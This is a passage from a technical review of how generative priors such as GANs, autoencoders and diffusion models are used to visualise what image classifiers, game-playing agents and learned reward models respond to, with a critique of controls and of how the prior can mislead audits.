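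The choice of layer also mattered. Codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced pictures full of repeated fragments, while codes from its sixth layer produced whole objects. Every number in the sixth layer depends on the whole picture, but each number in a convolutional layer depends on only a small area. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the fragments appear because the search has to adjust hundreds of these areas with nothing to coordinate them. Another possible explanation is that the convolutional codes are much longer and therefore harder to optimise. The sixth-layer code has 4,096 numbers, compared with 154,587 in a colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels.

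The resulting pictures of candles, table lamps and lawn mowers have natural colours and a coherent layout, and a comparison with the training photographs gave no sign that the generator was copying them. The generator also worked well on a network with AlexNet's design that recognises 205 kinds of places. On networks with other designs the pictures were worse, and human and animal faces came out badly throughout. Reward models usually differ from CaffeNet in both design and training data, so a generator built this way may need retraining before it is useful for them.

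One of their results is relevant to transitions and trajectories because it concerns sequences. They optimised 160-frame videos for a network that recognises human activities, and the videos jumped abruptly from frame to frame, which suggested that the network did not use the order of the frames. When they shuffled the frames of real videos, its classifications hardly changed.

### Whether a picture reflects the neuron or the generator

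A generator trained only on normal photographs tends to draw tidy objects, but it can still show that a neuron responds to abnormal images. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three new networks on 2,000 classes each. Half the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other half contained altered copies. The copies were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for the first network, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The pictures generated for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal.

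They also investigated classes whose pictures showed no complete object, such as dogs that appeared only as patches of fur. For each of five such classes, they moved the photographs showing a standard view of the object into a new class, then retrained the network. The pictures for the new classes' neurons then showed standard views, including a whole school bus with wheels and windows. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs had shown such a view, compared with 49% for the brambling, a bird the method had drawn well from the start. The incomplete pictures therefore reflected the training data, not a failure of the generator.

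These are good controls because the experimenters knew in advance what the neurons had learned. They show that the generator can produce unnatural pictures when the target neuron responds strongly to them, but not that every detail in a picture is there because the neuron responds to it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in the picture for "lawn mower" makes it more likely that the neuron has learned to respond to grass. But lawn mowers in photographs usually stand on grass, so a generator trained on such photographs might add grass even if the neuron doesn't respond to it. None of the altered classes tests this possibility.

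A recognisable picture is also weak evidence that a network performs well. Nguyen and colleagues trained one network on 10% of ImageNet. It classified 20.2% of new photographs correctly, compared with 57.4% for a network trained on the full dataset. Its pictures were worse but still recognisable.

A higher activation also did not mean a more recognisable picture. They therefore chose the penalty weight, number of steps and step size by trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking images. That is reasonable if the aim is clear pictures, but it favours settings under which the generator has the most influence on the image. Someone auditing a reward model would do better to fix the settings beforehand, or at least to show results for several settings.

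### Getting more than one answer

Searches from different random codes tended to end at almost the same picture. For the cardoon, a relative of the artichoke, the result was nearly always a close-up of a single plant against a green background. It resembled the nine training photographs that activated the neuron most, while cardoon photographs in general vary much more. In a follow-up the same year, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, treated the search as a form of random sampling. Each step adds three things to the current picture:

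$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(x) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) + \text{noise}$$

The first term makes the picture more plausible in general by increasing *p*(*x*), the probability density of *x* under the generative model. The second makes the classifier more confident of class *y*. For a reward model, the gradient of the predicted reward would replace this second term. The noise keeps the search from settling on one answer.

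Computing *p*(*x*) for a whole picture is usually impossible, but the formula needs only the gradient of its logarithm. A network *D* that removes noise can supply this. If *D* has learned to remove random noise of variance σ², then approximately

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) \approx \frac{D(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

When the network cleans up a picture, it changes the picture in the direction that makes it more plausible. Diffusion models are based on the same relation.

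Nguyen and colleagues applied these steps to the code instead of the pixels and got much more varied pictures. For a hidden neuron that earlier work had labelled a face detector, they got human faces, dog faces, and things that barely resemble a face, like the windows of a house. A single optimised picture would have shown only one of these. Their best version used noise on a scale of only 10⁻¹⁷, so it is closer to a search with a weak plausibility term than to true random sampling. When they gave the first term too much weight, the pictures became generic and no longer showed the class.

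### Three ways to write the constraint

These methods, and the later ones, combine plausibility with the target in one of three basic ways. For a reward model with predicted reward $\hat{R}$, the strictest allows only pictures that the generator can produce:

$$\max_z \; \hat{R}(G(z))$$

Restricting the search to outputs of *G* still leaves every output equally acceptable, including those from bizarre codes, so Nguyen and colleagues also had to bound the codes.

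Alternatively, the search may consider any input but pay a penalty for implausible ones:

$$\max_x \; \hat{R}(x) + \lambda \log p(x)$$

The prior strength λ sets how heavily plausibility is weighted against predicted reward. A sufficiently implausible input loses more from the prior term than it can gain from the reward term, unless the reward model's error on that input is very large.

It is also possible not to maximise anything, and to draw inputs at random from a version of the prior that favours high predicted reward:

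$$x \sim q(x), \qquad q(x) \propto p(x)\, \exp\!\left(\hat{R}(x)/\beta\right)$$

With a large β the samples look like ordinary data, and with a small β they concentrate on inputs with high predicted reward.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a reason for this exponential form. Suppose that the average predicted reward of the samples must be at least *m*, and that their distribution *q* should otherwise stay as close as possible to the prior *p*. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) over samples from *q*, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same. Minimising it with a multiplier 1/β for the reward requirement and a multiplier μ to make the probabilities add up to 1 gives, at every *x*,

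$$\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + 1 - \frac{\hat{R}(x)}{\beta} + \mu = 0$$

Solving for *q*(*x*) gives the sampling formula above. No other distribution reaches the same average reward while staying as close to the prior. For example, keeping only inputs above a fixed cut-off generally takes the samples further from ordinary data for the same average reward. Many of the inputs it keeps also barely pass, so a small change in the cut-off can replace many of them.

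With λ = β, the penalised search finds the single most probable input under *q*, because $\beta \log q(x)$ equals $\hat{R}(x) + \beta \log p(x)$ plus a constant. Zhou and colleagues show that in high dimensions the most probable input can be very unusual. For example, if 100 numbers are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable list is all zeros, but a typical list lies at a distance of about 10 from it. By their bound, the chance that a random list lies within a distance of 5 of the all-zero list is below one in a million. An optimised picture may similarly lack the ordinary irregularities that nearly every real picture has.

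### Diffusion models as the source of plausibility

Recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which cover a much wider range of pictures than the generators of 2016. Zhou and colleagues use one to sample from the third formula. At each denoising step, their program estimates what the finished picture will look like, runs the network under study on this estimate, and shifts the picture slightly in the direction that raises the target. They prove that an idealised version of the method samples exactly from the formula, but the working program only approximates that version. The program is slower and needs more memory than direct optimisation.

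The method was tested on DINOv3, a large vision network. The network's activity was first split into separate features with a variant of a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to describe a layer's activity with few active features at a time, each ideally with one meaning). For 100 randomly chosen features, four people and two AI models rated how clearly sets of four images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made them. The four people gave the diffusion samples an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for images from MACO, which optimises a picture directly, and 1.95 for images from DiffExplainer, which optimises the text conditioning of a diffusion model. The target features were active at similar levels in all three cases. The ratings measure clarity but not accuracy, because nobody knows what the features really respond to.

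In another of their experiments, they added a second target, agreement with a text description, and increased it while keeping the DINOv3 feature at roughly the same activation (between 16.1 and 17.7). The subject of the pictures changed completely. Very different pictures can therefore have roughly the same score, and which one the search produces depends on whatever else steers it, including the prior.

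*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) searches over words. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence, Stable Diffusion (a widely used image generator) draws what the sentence describes, and gradients from the classifier improve the choice of words. This is the strictest of the three constraints, with a few words as the code. A person can read the result directly, but the search cannot express anything hard to put into words. The generated images helped to show that one classifier's five most active features for the class "dog sled" all responded to something other than a sled.

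Their comparison with plain prompts shows how much the search adds. They took 30 classes, half of which the classifier recognised by central features of the object and half by incidental ones such as the background. For the first half, the optimised prompts activated the class in 88% of images and the bare class name did so in 86%. For the second half, the figures were 63% and 43%, with large differences between classes. The generator's ordinary output is therefore nearly as good as the optimised output when the classifier relies on features people would expect. The search mainly helps when the classifier relies on unexpected features, which an audit is meant to find.

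The search can also start from an existing photograph. *DiG-IN* (2023) adjusts a diffusion model's starting noise and text conditioning to raise or lower a neuron's activation, and penalises changes to the main object so that only the background can change much. The same approach in CoinRun would hold the figure and the coin fixed while varying their surroundings, to show whether the predicted reward depends on the wall behind them.

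Searching in a compressed space does not guarantee plausible results, however. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualised features inside Stable Diffusion, which works on compressed pictures. They optimised a compressed picture directly and decoded it only at the end. Without a starting image, every search collapsed into noise. They had to start from an image generated with the target feature artificially strengthened, and to penalise values outside the range the decoder normally handles. With these measures, one feature produced human figures and another produced diagonal strokes.

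### A two-feature example

A small calculation shows how a prior can mislead even when everything works as intended. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any of these studies. Suppose that an input consists of just two features, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and that the predicted reward is a weighted sum of them, $\hat{R}(x) = w \cdot x$. Suppose also that plausible inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly they vary together. Then log *p*(*x*) is $-\tfrac{1}{2} x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$ plus a constant, and the penalised search maximises

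$$w \cdot x - \frac{\lambda}{2}\, x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$$

Setting the gradient $w - \lambda \Sigma^{-1} x$ to zero gives the optimised input

$$x^* = \frac{\Sigma w}{\lambda}$$

The table gives the result for two cases with λ = 1:

| | Correlated features | Unequal variation |
|---|---|---|
| Variances | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.01 |
| Correlation | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reward weights *w* | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |
| Optimised input | (1, 0.9) | (1, 0.05) |

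In the first case, let $x_1$ measure contact with the coin and $x_2$ measure how much of the closing wall is in view. The reward does not depend on $x_2$, yet $x_2$ is almost as large as $x_1$ in the optimised input. The prior adds the wall because it nearly always appears when there is contact with the coin, and vice versa. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the model rewards walls.

The second case has the opposite problem. Let $x_2$ be the coin's height above the ground, which hardly varies in the recordings. The predicted reward is five times as sensitive to height as to $x_1$, but the optimised input has a height of only 0.05 because a larger change would make it too implausible. Height would seem unimportant from the picture, although an agent that found a way to change it could collect a lot of undeserved reward.

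Both results arise because Σ*w* is the covariance of each feature with the predicted reward over ordinary data. The optimised input therefore shows the features that usually accompany a high predicted reward, whereas *w* gives the features the network responds to. A prior that includes the correlation removes the main advantage that Olah and colleagues saw in optimised inputs over a dataset's top-scoring examples.

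Sampling helps somewhat. With β = 1, the third formula gives a normal distribution with mean (1, 0.9) and the same covariance Σ. The average sample is as misleading as the optimum, but individual samples differ. Some show contact with little wall, and their predicted reward is just as high. A researcher who compares enough samples and their predicted rewards can work out that the wall makes no difference.

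Real reward models are not linear and real pictures do not follow a normal distribution, so the example does not indicate how large these effects are in practice. It does show that they can occur even when the search and the generator have no flaws.

### Choices that affect the result

The generator's training data determine what counts as plausible. A prior for a game normally learns from recorded play, as the autoencoder in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* did for Atari games. If the same recordings trained the reward model, the search stays mostly among situations where training has already corrected the reward model's errors. A generator trained only on Filan's recordings would probably never put a coin above the figure. Adding recordings from random or badly trained agents would widen the search to situations that a new agent might reach. Data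 from outside the task can also leave gaps. Nguyen and colleagues' follow-up generator failed to draw good "people" or "giraffe" pictures for a captioning network because neither was a category in its training set. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images can hide unnatural inputs to which the network responds. The noise that Filan's networks scored so highly is an input of this kind.

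A long code with many local details constrains the search little because it can describe nearly anything, including noise, but a short code may leave out something that affects the reward. In the second case of the example, an autoencoder with a one-number code and a linear decoder would keep $x_1$, which accounts for 99% of the variance, and drop $x_2$, so no search over its codes could reveal the reward model's strongest sensitivity.

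Small objects are at risk for a similar reason. An object of 5 by 5 pixels covers 0.6% of a 64 by 64 picture, so a generator trained to minimise the average pixel error is penalised very little for blurring it or leaving it out. But in many games the reward depends entirely on an object of about that size. A discriminator may reduce the blur, since the pictures became blurrier when Nguyen and colleagues removed the discriminator's part of the training in their follow-up. But a discriminator only penalises pictures for looking unrealistic, and a missing coin doesn't make a CoinRun picture look unrealistic.

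The prior strength λ has no natural value. In the two-feature example, λ = 0.1 would give (10, 9), far outside ordinary data, and λ = 10 would give (0.1, 0.09), close to an average input. The right setting also depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying all predicted rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. Adding a constant to the rewards changes nothing, so the arbitrary zero point of a preference-trained reward model does not affect the result. It is sensible to show results for several values of λ, as the ReQueST paper does for synthesised trajectories, to see which features appear while the inputs are still plausible and which appear only when the constraint is weak.

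Starting points can also determine the outcome. Szokalski and Modrzejewski's starting images already contained whatever strengthening the feature had added, so a human figure in the final picture could in principle be left over from the start. At one stage of denoising, the pictures for their human-figure feature did resemble the starting image, with an activation of 1.8 compared with 6.7 at the best stage. They used five random seeds for each feature and compared the results with dataset examples, which makes such leftovers easier to notice. Starting from situations that lack the suspected feature is a stricter test.

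The number of samples limits what a researcher can expect to see. Suppose a reward model gives high reward to two kinds of situation, one of which makes up 10% of the high-reward samples. A set of four such samples will include none of the rarer kind about 66% of the time, and a set of 20 about 12% of the time. Repeating an optimisation can't replace sampling if every run gives the same result, as with the cardoons.

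### Controls for the generator's contribution

The easiest control is to draw samples from the same prior without any optimisation and show them, with their predicted rewards, next to the optimised inputs. In CoinRun, the figure would be in the centre of both sets, so a reader can tell that its position comes from the prior. Comparing the predicted rewards shows how much the search has raised them. If a few unoptimised samples score as high as the optimised ones, keeping the best of many samples (best-of-*n* selection) would have worked as well. For a generator with no natural way of drawing random codes, such as Nguyen and colleagues' from 2016, reconstructions of real pictures can be used instead.

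This control does not catch correlated features. In the first case of the example, unoptimised samples average (0, 0) and the optimised input is (1, 0.9), so the wall seems to matter. Changing the optimised input to (1, 0) removes the wall but leaves the predicted reward at 1, which shows that the wall does not affect it. In the second case, the edit has to add something instead. Raising the height by one standard deviation, or 0.1, raises the predicted reward by 0.5, but the researcher has to think of testing height first, because nothing in the picture suggests that it matters.

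To check whether the generator loses details that the reward model needs, a researcher can pass real rewarded transitions through the encoder and decoder and compare the predicted rewards before and after. If the predictions fall from about 10 to about 0, the generator has probably lost the coin or changed some other necessary detail. Searches with that generator would then be uninformative about coins.

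Another comparison is to run the same search on a reward network with random weights. Anything that appears for both the random and the trained network is unlikely to reflect what the trained one has learned. The most demanding control, modelled on Nguyen and colleagues' altered classes, is to train a reward model with a known fault, such as a reward for standing next to a wall, and see whether the search reveals it. If the search misses the planted fault, then finding no faults in a real reward model gives little assurance that it has none.

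## Game-playing agents visualised through a learned model of game states

In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal used a generative model of game frames to look for faults in trained agents. Their searches targeted the agents' outputs rather than a reward model's, and for most of the agents these outputs were estimated action values. The search would work on a reward model with little change, because a predicted reward can take the place of an action value. The pictures would need a different interpretation, though, because an action value also includes all expected later reward.

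Most of the agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN receives a frame *s* and outputs a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a*. This number estimates the discounted total reward if the agent takes that action now and then always chooses the action with the highest value.

### A generator trained with the agent's help

Searches starting from noise had failed on these agents, even with blurring, random shifts, rotations, scaling, cropping and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder for each game. They recorded 10,000 frames while the agent played, with one action in ten chosen at random. The autoencoder learned to compress each frame into a latent code of 100 numbers, whereas a colour picture of 84 by 84 pixels contains 21,168. Training took about four hours on one graphics card. The generator produces colour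 pictures because they are easier for people to read, and the program converts them to greyscale before passing them to the agent, which takes only greyscale input.

Rupprecht and colleagues changed the autoencoder's usual reconstruction error and added a term for the agent's outputs:

$$L(s) = L_p(s) + \eta\, L_a(s) + \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}\left(f(s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

Here *f*(*s*) is the encoder's output, a mean and a spread for each of the 100 numbers. The weights were η = 0.001 and κ = 0.0001.

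The reconstruction term $L_p$ compares the frame *s* with its reconstruction $\hat{s}$ pixel by pixel, but weights each pixel by the agent's saliency:

$$L_p(s) = \sum_i w_i\,(\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2, \qquad w_i = \frac{|\partial \pi(s)/\partial s_i|}{\sum_j |\partial \pi(s)/\partial s_j|}$$

For a DQN, π(*s*) is the highest action value. The weighting is meant to preserve small objects, which an ordinary autoencoder tends to lose. If a ball covers only four pixels of an 84 by 84 frame but receives a fifth of the saliency, leaving it out adds about 350 times as much to the loss as it would without the weighting. In eight random frames from the submarine game Seaquest, most of the weight fell on the player's submarine and nearby enemies.

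The agreement term $L_a$ is the squared difference between the agent's outputs on the real frame and on the reconstruction. It penalises a reconstruction that looks right but leads the agent to value its actions differently.

The KL term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal distribution. It lets the search start from a random code that decodes to a reasonable picture.

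### Good, bad and critical states

After training, the generator stays fixed and the search adjusts only the code. More exactly, it adjusts a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code, and the decoder *g* draws a picture from that distribution. If *x* stands for these means and spreads, gradient descent lowers

$$E(x) = T\left(A(g(x))\right) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(x\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

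where *A* gives the agent's outputs and *T* is the target. This is the penalised search from the previous section with the signs reversed. For each number in the code, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

It is zero for a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and it grows without limit as the spread approaches zero. The search therefore can't settle on one exact code, and a good result has to work for a range of similar codes.

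Several targets use a smooth version of the maximum, which has a useful gradient for every action:

$$M(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

For two actions with values 1 and 3, this gives 2.76 when β is 1 and almost exactly 3 when β is 5. The smooth minimum is $m(q) = -M(-q)$. The main targets are:

| Target | What the search changes | The state it looks for |
|---|---|---|
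| T⁺ | raises the lowest action value, *m*(*q*) | every action leads to a good outcome |
| T⁻ | lowers the highest action value, *M*(*q*) | even the best action leads to little reward |
| T± | widens the gap *M*(*q*) − *m*(*q*) | one action is much better than another |
| Single action | raises the value of one chosen action | the agent rates that action highly |

Rupprecht and colleagues ran such searches on 50 Atari games. For Seaquest, T⁻ produced a situation shortly before the player loses. For Name This Game, an underwater game, T± produced a scene near the pipe that refills the player's air. For Kung Fu Master, T± produced enemies approaching from both sides while the player had little health left, so the order of attack was critical.

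These pictures are far easier to read than those from searches that start from noise, but their clarity comes mainly from the generator. The method also produced reasonable pictures for Montezuma's Revenge, where the DQN had failed to learn a meaningful policy. For nearly every game, the supplement shows four random samples for only one target, so readers can't compare them with unoptimised samples, or with samples for the opposite target, to see what the search added.

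T± has no counterpart for a reward model that outputs one number per input, but Filan's CoinRun networks predict a separate reward for each action. They also receive the next observation, which should mostly determine whether the figure has reached the coin. If a T± search on such a network found plausible transitions where the predicted rewards differed greatly between actions, that would suggest an error.

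### Low oxygen in Seaquest

The submarine in Seaquest has to surface before its oxygen runs out. When Rupprecht and colleagues generated pictures that maximised the value of a single action, many showed a low oxygen meter. This makes sense for "up", the only action that helps when oxygen is low, but the meter was also low in pictures for all the other actions. The researchers concluded that the DQN had not learned how important it is to surface. They then watched it play several times and found that the main cause of death was suffocation rather than collision with enemies.

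The pictures suggested this weakness, and the playthroughs confirm it. The pictures alone are weaker evidence, because nobody reported how often low oxygen appears in unoptimised samples. An agent that regularly suffocates runs its oxygen down from full to empty each time, so its recordings contain many low-oxygen frames. A generator trained on those recordings will produce low-oxygen images fairly often, whatever the optimisation target.

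A second experiment shows how much the interpretation depends on the target. A T± search on Seaquest also produced low oxygen for an agent trained with ACKTR, a different reinforcement learning algorithm. This time, Rupprecht and colleagues took low oxygen as a sign that the agent distinguished between surviving and suffocating. Both interpretations are reasonable, since T± searches for states in which the choice of action matters, but low oxygen is then evidence for opposite conclusions about the two agents. Comparing how often it appears under each target, and without any target, would give both conclusions stronger support.

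Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found the DQN's weakness by reviewing the 10,000 recorded frames, but consider a handful of samples much easier to review. Watching a few games would also have been easy. Reward models have no equally direct check, because bad behaviour may come from the policy instead of the reward. The closest equivalent is to construct transitions whose correct reward is known, as Filan did by moving coins.

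### Playing through the generator's reconstructions

To test whether the generator preserved what the agent needs, Rupprecht and colleagues had agents play while seeing only reconstructed frames. If a reconstruction loses nothing important, the score should not change. The table gives average scores over 20 runs:

| What the agent sees | Pong | Atlantis | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
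| Reconstructions from an ordinary autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Reconstructions with saliency weighting only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Reconstructions from the full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's. With an ordinary autoencoder, the agent went from winning clearly to losing. Rupprecht and colleagues attribute this to the missing ball. Saliency weighting recovered about half of the lost points, and the agreement term recovered the rest. In Q\*bert, the full method recovered only 5 of the 38 lost points. Pictures of Q\*bert states may therefore lack much of what the agent responds to, even if they look fine.

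The result for Pong is less conclusive than it seems, because the agent that plays the test games is also the one used in training, where the agreement term rewards the generator for reconstructions that produce the same agent outputs as the original frames. The generator could achieve this without drawing a visible ball, by changing a few pixels in a way that affects this agent as the ball would. The score shows that the reconstruction gives the agent the information it needs, but not that a person could find that information in the picture. A fairer test would have a separately trained agent play on the same reconstructions.

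The same problem would affect the control described in the previous section, which compares predicted rewards before and after real transitions pass through the generator. If the generator has been trained to keep the reward model's predictions unchanged, similar predicted rewards no longer show that the generator has preserved the coin.

### What a generator hides when it depends on the agent

Saliency weighting makes the generator draw accurately whatever affects the agent and neglect everything else. Suppose a CoinRun reward model responds to the wall at the end of the level and ignores the coin. A generator trained with that model's saliency would draw sharp walls and might leave the coins out. The optimised pictures would then show walls without coins, correctly suggesting that the model does not depend on coins. But the viewer could not tell whether coins were missing only from the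 high-scoring pictures or from everything the generator draws. The viewer also could not judge whether the reward for a pictured situation is correct, since that depends on whether the figure is touching a coin.

Rupprecht and colleagues recognise that saliency maps may be poor explanations, and use them only to direct the generator's attention. They also cite a finding that some saliency methods give believable maps even for networks with random weights. If that applies to the method they use, guided backpropagation, the saliency weights may partly follow the shapes in a frame regardless of what the agent has learned. The generator would then depend less on the agent, but would also be less likely to preserve the details the agent uses.

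The agreement term has a different drawback. It is meant to prevent fooling examples, in which a picture resembles a real frame but the agent responds to something else. Preventing them helps when studying how an agent sees ordinary play. But someone auditing a reward model wants to find small changes that greatly raise the predicted reward, particularly if an agent could make those changes in the game. A generator trained to avoid fooling examples could hide them.

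Leaving out both terms is also a poor solution, as the ordinary autoencoder's results in Pong show. One could instead choose the pixel weights without using the network under study, for example by giving extra weight to moving objects or by averaging the saliency of several separately trained networks. This would preserve small objects even if the network under study ignored them.

Other generators for agents also depend on the network they explain. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022) trained a variational autoencoder whose latent code holds both the observation and variables describing the agent's behaviour. It changed the code by gradient steps, or moved it towards the codes of stored cases. This makes it easy to search for a chosen outcome, but the generator has learned from the agent's record which pictures go with which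 outcomes. A correlation in that record, such as the one between coins and walls, can therefore appear in the result even if the agent doesn't use it.

### New states and missing pedestrians

A generator that only reproduced its training frames would be no better than searching the recordings. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore compared generated states with their closest training frames, counting a pixel as different if a colour channel differed by more than 25%. On average, a quarter of the pixels differed. The share was above 20% in 73% of the samples and above 30% in 16%.

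This makes simple copying unlikely, but blur and drawing errors also count as differences. It would help to measure how far new real frames are from their closest training frames, since the generated frames might be no more novel. In an example from Seaquest, the training frame with the most similar target score showed the submarine in a similar situation with the enemies in other places. The generator had usefully rearranged familiar objects, but it had not produced a kind of situation that the recordings lack.

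The difference matters in their experiments with a driving simulator. They trained an agent to drive fast while avoiding pedestrians and swerving, then searched for states in which it would brake. Cars and people were prominent in the results, but one sample showed an empty road, which revealed that the agent sometimes braked for no reason.

In another experiment, Rupprecht and colleagues trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then generated 16 states with a low expected return. The samples contained traffic lights, other cars and intersections, but none showed the car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent had not learned how serious such a collision would be. When they moved it to a simulator where people crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

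The prediction was correct, but the pedestrians may have been missing for another reason. If the generator was trained on drives in the first simulator, its training data included few or no people stepping in front of a car, so it might not have generated one even for an agent that valued such states correctly. Chance may also have contributed, because 16 samples can miss a fairly rare kind of state. A direct test would be to add a pedestrian in front of the car in an existing frame and measure the value the agent assigns to it.

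The reward in this simulator penalised hitting pedestrians. The problem was that the agent had little experience of the situations in which the penalty applies.

### Changing a real frame with a generative model

Some methods start from a real frame rather than a random code, and use a generative model to make a similar frame in which the agent would act differently. This new frame is called a counterfactual state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only five methods that explain agents this way.

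*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) trains its generator on frames paired with the agent's action probabilities. Unlike the generator for Seaquest, this one has an encoder that learns to leave out information about the choice of action. The method then changes the latent code in the direction that makes another action more probable. It combines two special kinds of autoencoder to reduce the "holes" found in an ordinary autoencoder's latent space, which are regions where codes decode into unrealistic pictures.

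*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) groups frames by the action the agent takes in them, then uses StarGAN, a type of GAN, to translate a frame from one group to another. In a user study, its pictures worked best for analysing which strategies different agents pursue.

Starting from a real frame doesn't guarantee a sensible result. *SAFE-RL* (2024) criticises both methods for often producing implausible or meaningless pictures, and suggests using saliency to limit what may change. The survey shows a counterfactual state from Ms. Pac-Man in which the agent chooses to move left although Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the picture, so here too the generator has lost a small but essential object.

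These methods explain actions, and no published study appears to have combined a GAN or diffusion prior with a learned reward network in a game. Such a study could search for the smallest plausible change that takes a CoinRun transition's predicted reward from 10 to 0. The model would be responding to the right object if this change removed the coin, but not if it removed only the wall.

### Values and rewards in practice

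Rupprecht and colleagues describe T⁺ and T⁻ as producing high-reward and low-reward states, but the targets are action values. For an ideal agent, the two are related by

$$Q(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s, a, s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\right]$$

A state can have a high value because the next step earns a reward, because many later steps do, or for both reasons. In Pong, for example, a high-value state might show the ball heading towards the opponent, whose paddle is too far away to reach it.

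The discount factor also affects what a value picture shows. Rupprecht and colleagues used 0.95 for their Atari agents, so a reward 20 steps away counts for 36% of its full amount, and one 100 steps away for only 0.6%. The CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* used 0.999, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for 90%. With the lower factor, even perfect value estimates would depend very little on oxygen that will last another 100 steps. Part of the weakness in Seaquest may therefore come from the discount factor. On most steps, a reward model could be correct without using the oxygen meter, because low oxygen does not in itself reduce the score.

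Values also depend on the agent's skill. A poor player and a good player of the same game can assign very different values to the same state, and both can be right about their own prospects. A low-value state may therefore be dangerous, or it may be one that this agent handles badly. A reward model scores what happens in a transition, so visualisations of it should not depend on who is playing, except through the data used to train it.

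The distinction is less clear when a reward model is trained on comparisons of whole trajectories. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* trained Atari reward networks on ranked trajectories. In Beam Rider, the observation with the highest predicted reward shows the player destroying an enemy ship, as expected of a reward. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, however, the study found that the network puts most of the reward weight on the remaining bricks, with some attention to the ball and paddle. Rankings constrain only the total reward over a trajectory, so a network can rank games correctly by rewarding every step on which few bricks are left, without singling out the moment when a brick breaks. A high-reward picture from such a network may show progress instead of a scoring event, much as a value picture would.

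### Generating whole sequences of play

A single frame can't show why an agent's value rises or falls, or how the agent uses what it saw earlier. Recurrent agents, which carry an internal memory from one step to the next, are particularly hard to explain from single frames. To address this, Lee Sharkey, Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick built a generator that produces whole sequences of a recurrent agent playing CoinRun. They did this work at AI Safety Camp, where new collaborators carry out a research project together. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft article without named authors, describes what appears to be the same system in more detail.

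The difficulty is that an agent's actions affect what it sees next. If an agent presses a light switch, the light changes its next observation, but this effect passes through the world outside the network. A normal game program provides no gradient for that part of the chain. The team therefore trained a neural network to imitate the game. In outline, each step of a generated sequence works like this:

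$$o_t = D(h_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, c_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = F(h_t, a_t)$$

The latent code sets the simulator's starting state $h_1$. The decoder *D* draws an observation from the current state, the agent π chooses an action from that observation and its memory $c_t$, and the simulator *F* uses the action to compute the next state. Every part is differentiable, so gradients can flow from the agent's output at a late step back through the earlier actions and observations to the latent code.

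The simulator and the agent together form the decoder of a variational autoencoder. The agent's weights stay fixed while the simulator trains. According to the draft, the simulated game remains roughly realistic with an untrained agent or a fixed rule that always jumps right. This suggests that the simulator has learned how the game works and not just what this agent usually does.

Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, in *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, the slides of a talk that Sharkey gave, present several searches over the latent code. Some maximise or minimise the agent's value output over a whole sequence. Others look for a rising value by maximising the difference between the two halves of a sequence of *N* steps:

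$$\max_z \; \left(\sum_{t > N/2} V_t - \sum_{t \le N/2} V_t\right)$$

Minimising the same difference produces a falling value. The team also searched for specific sequences of actions and for sequences that strongly activate a single neuron in the agent's memory. The value and action searches worked for whole and partial sequences, but most single neurons were hard to interpret because they responded to different features in different contexts. The draft reports that combinations of neurons gave more meaningful results, but it still has placeholders instead of the features' names.

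It also describes a test in which the researchers altered the agent's memory. Whenever the memory moved in the direction associated with a buzzsaw, they moved it in the direction associated with a box, which is safe to land on. The agent then reportedly jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. This would be good evidence that the researchers had interpreted the directions correctly, but the draft gives no figures for the increase.

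The simulated games had a low resolution, and the team had to replace CoinRun's backgrounds with plain black. In some samples, play continued even after the figure had reached the coin. A richer game, CaveFlyer, seemed too complex for a simulator of that size, although the team did not finish training one. The sequences also contained only the agent's most probable action at each step, so they could not show its less likely actions.

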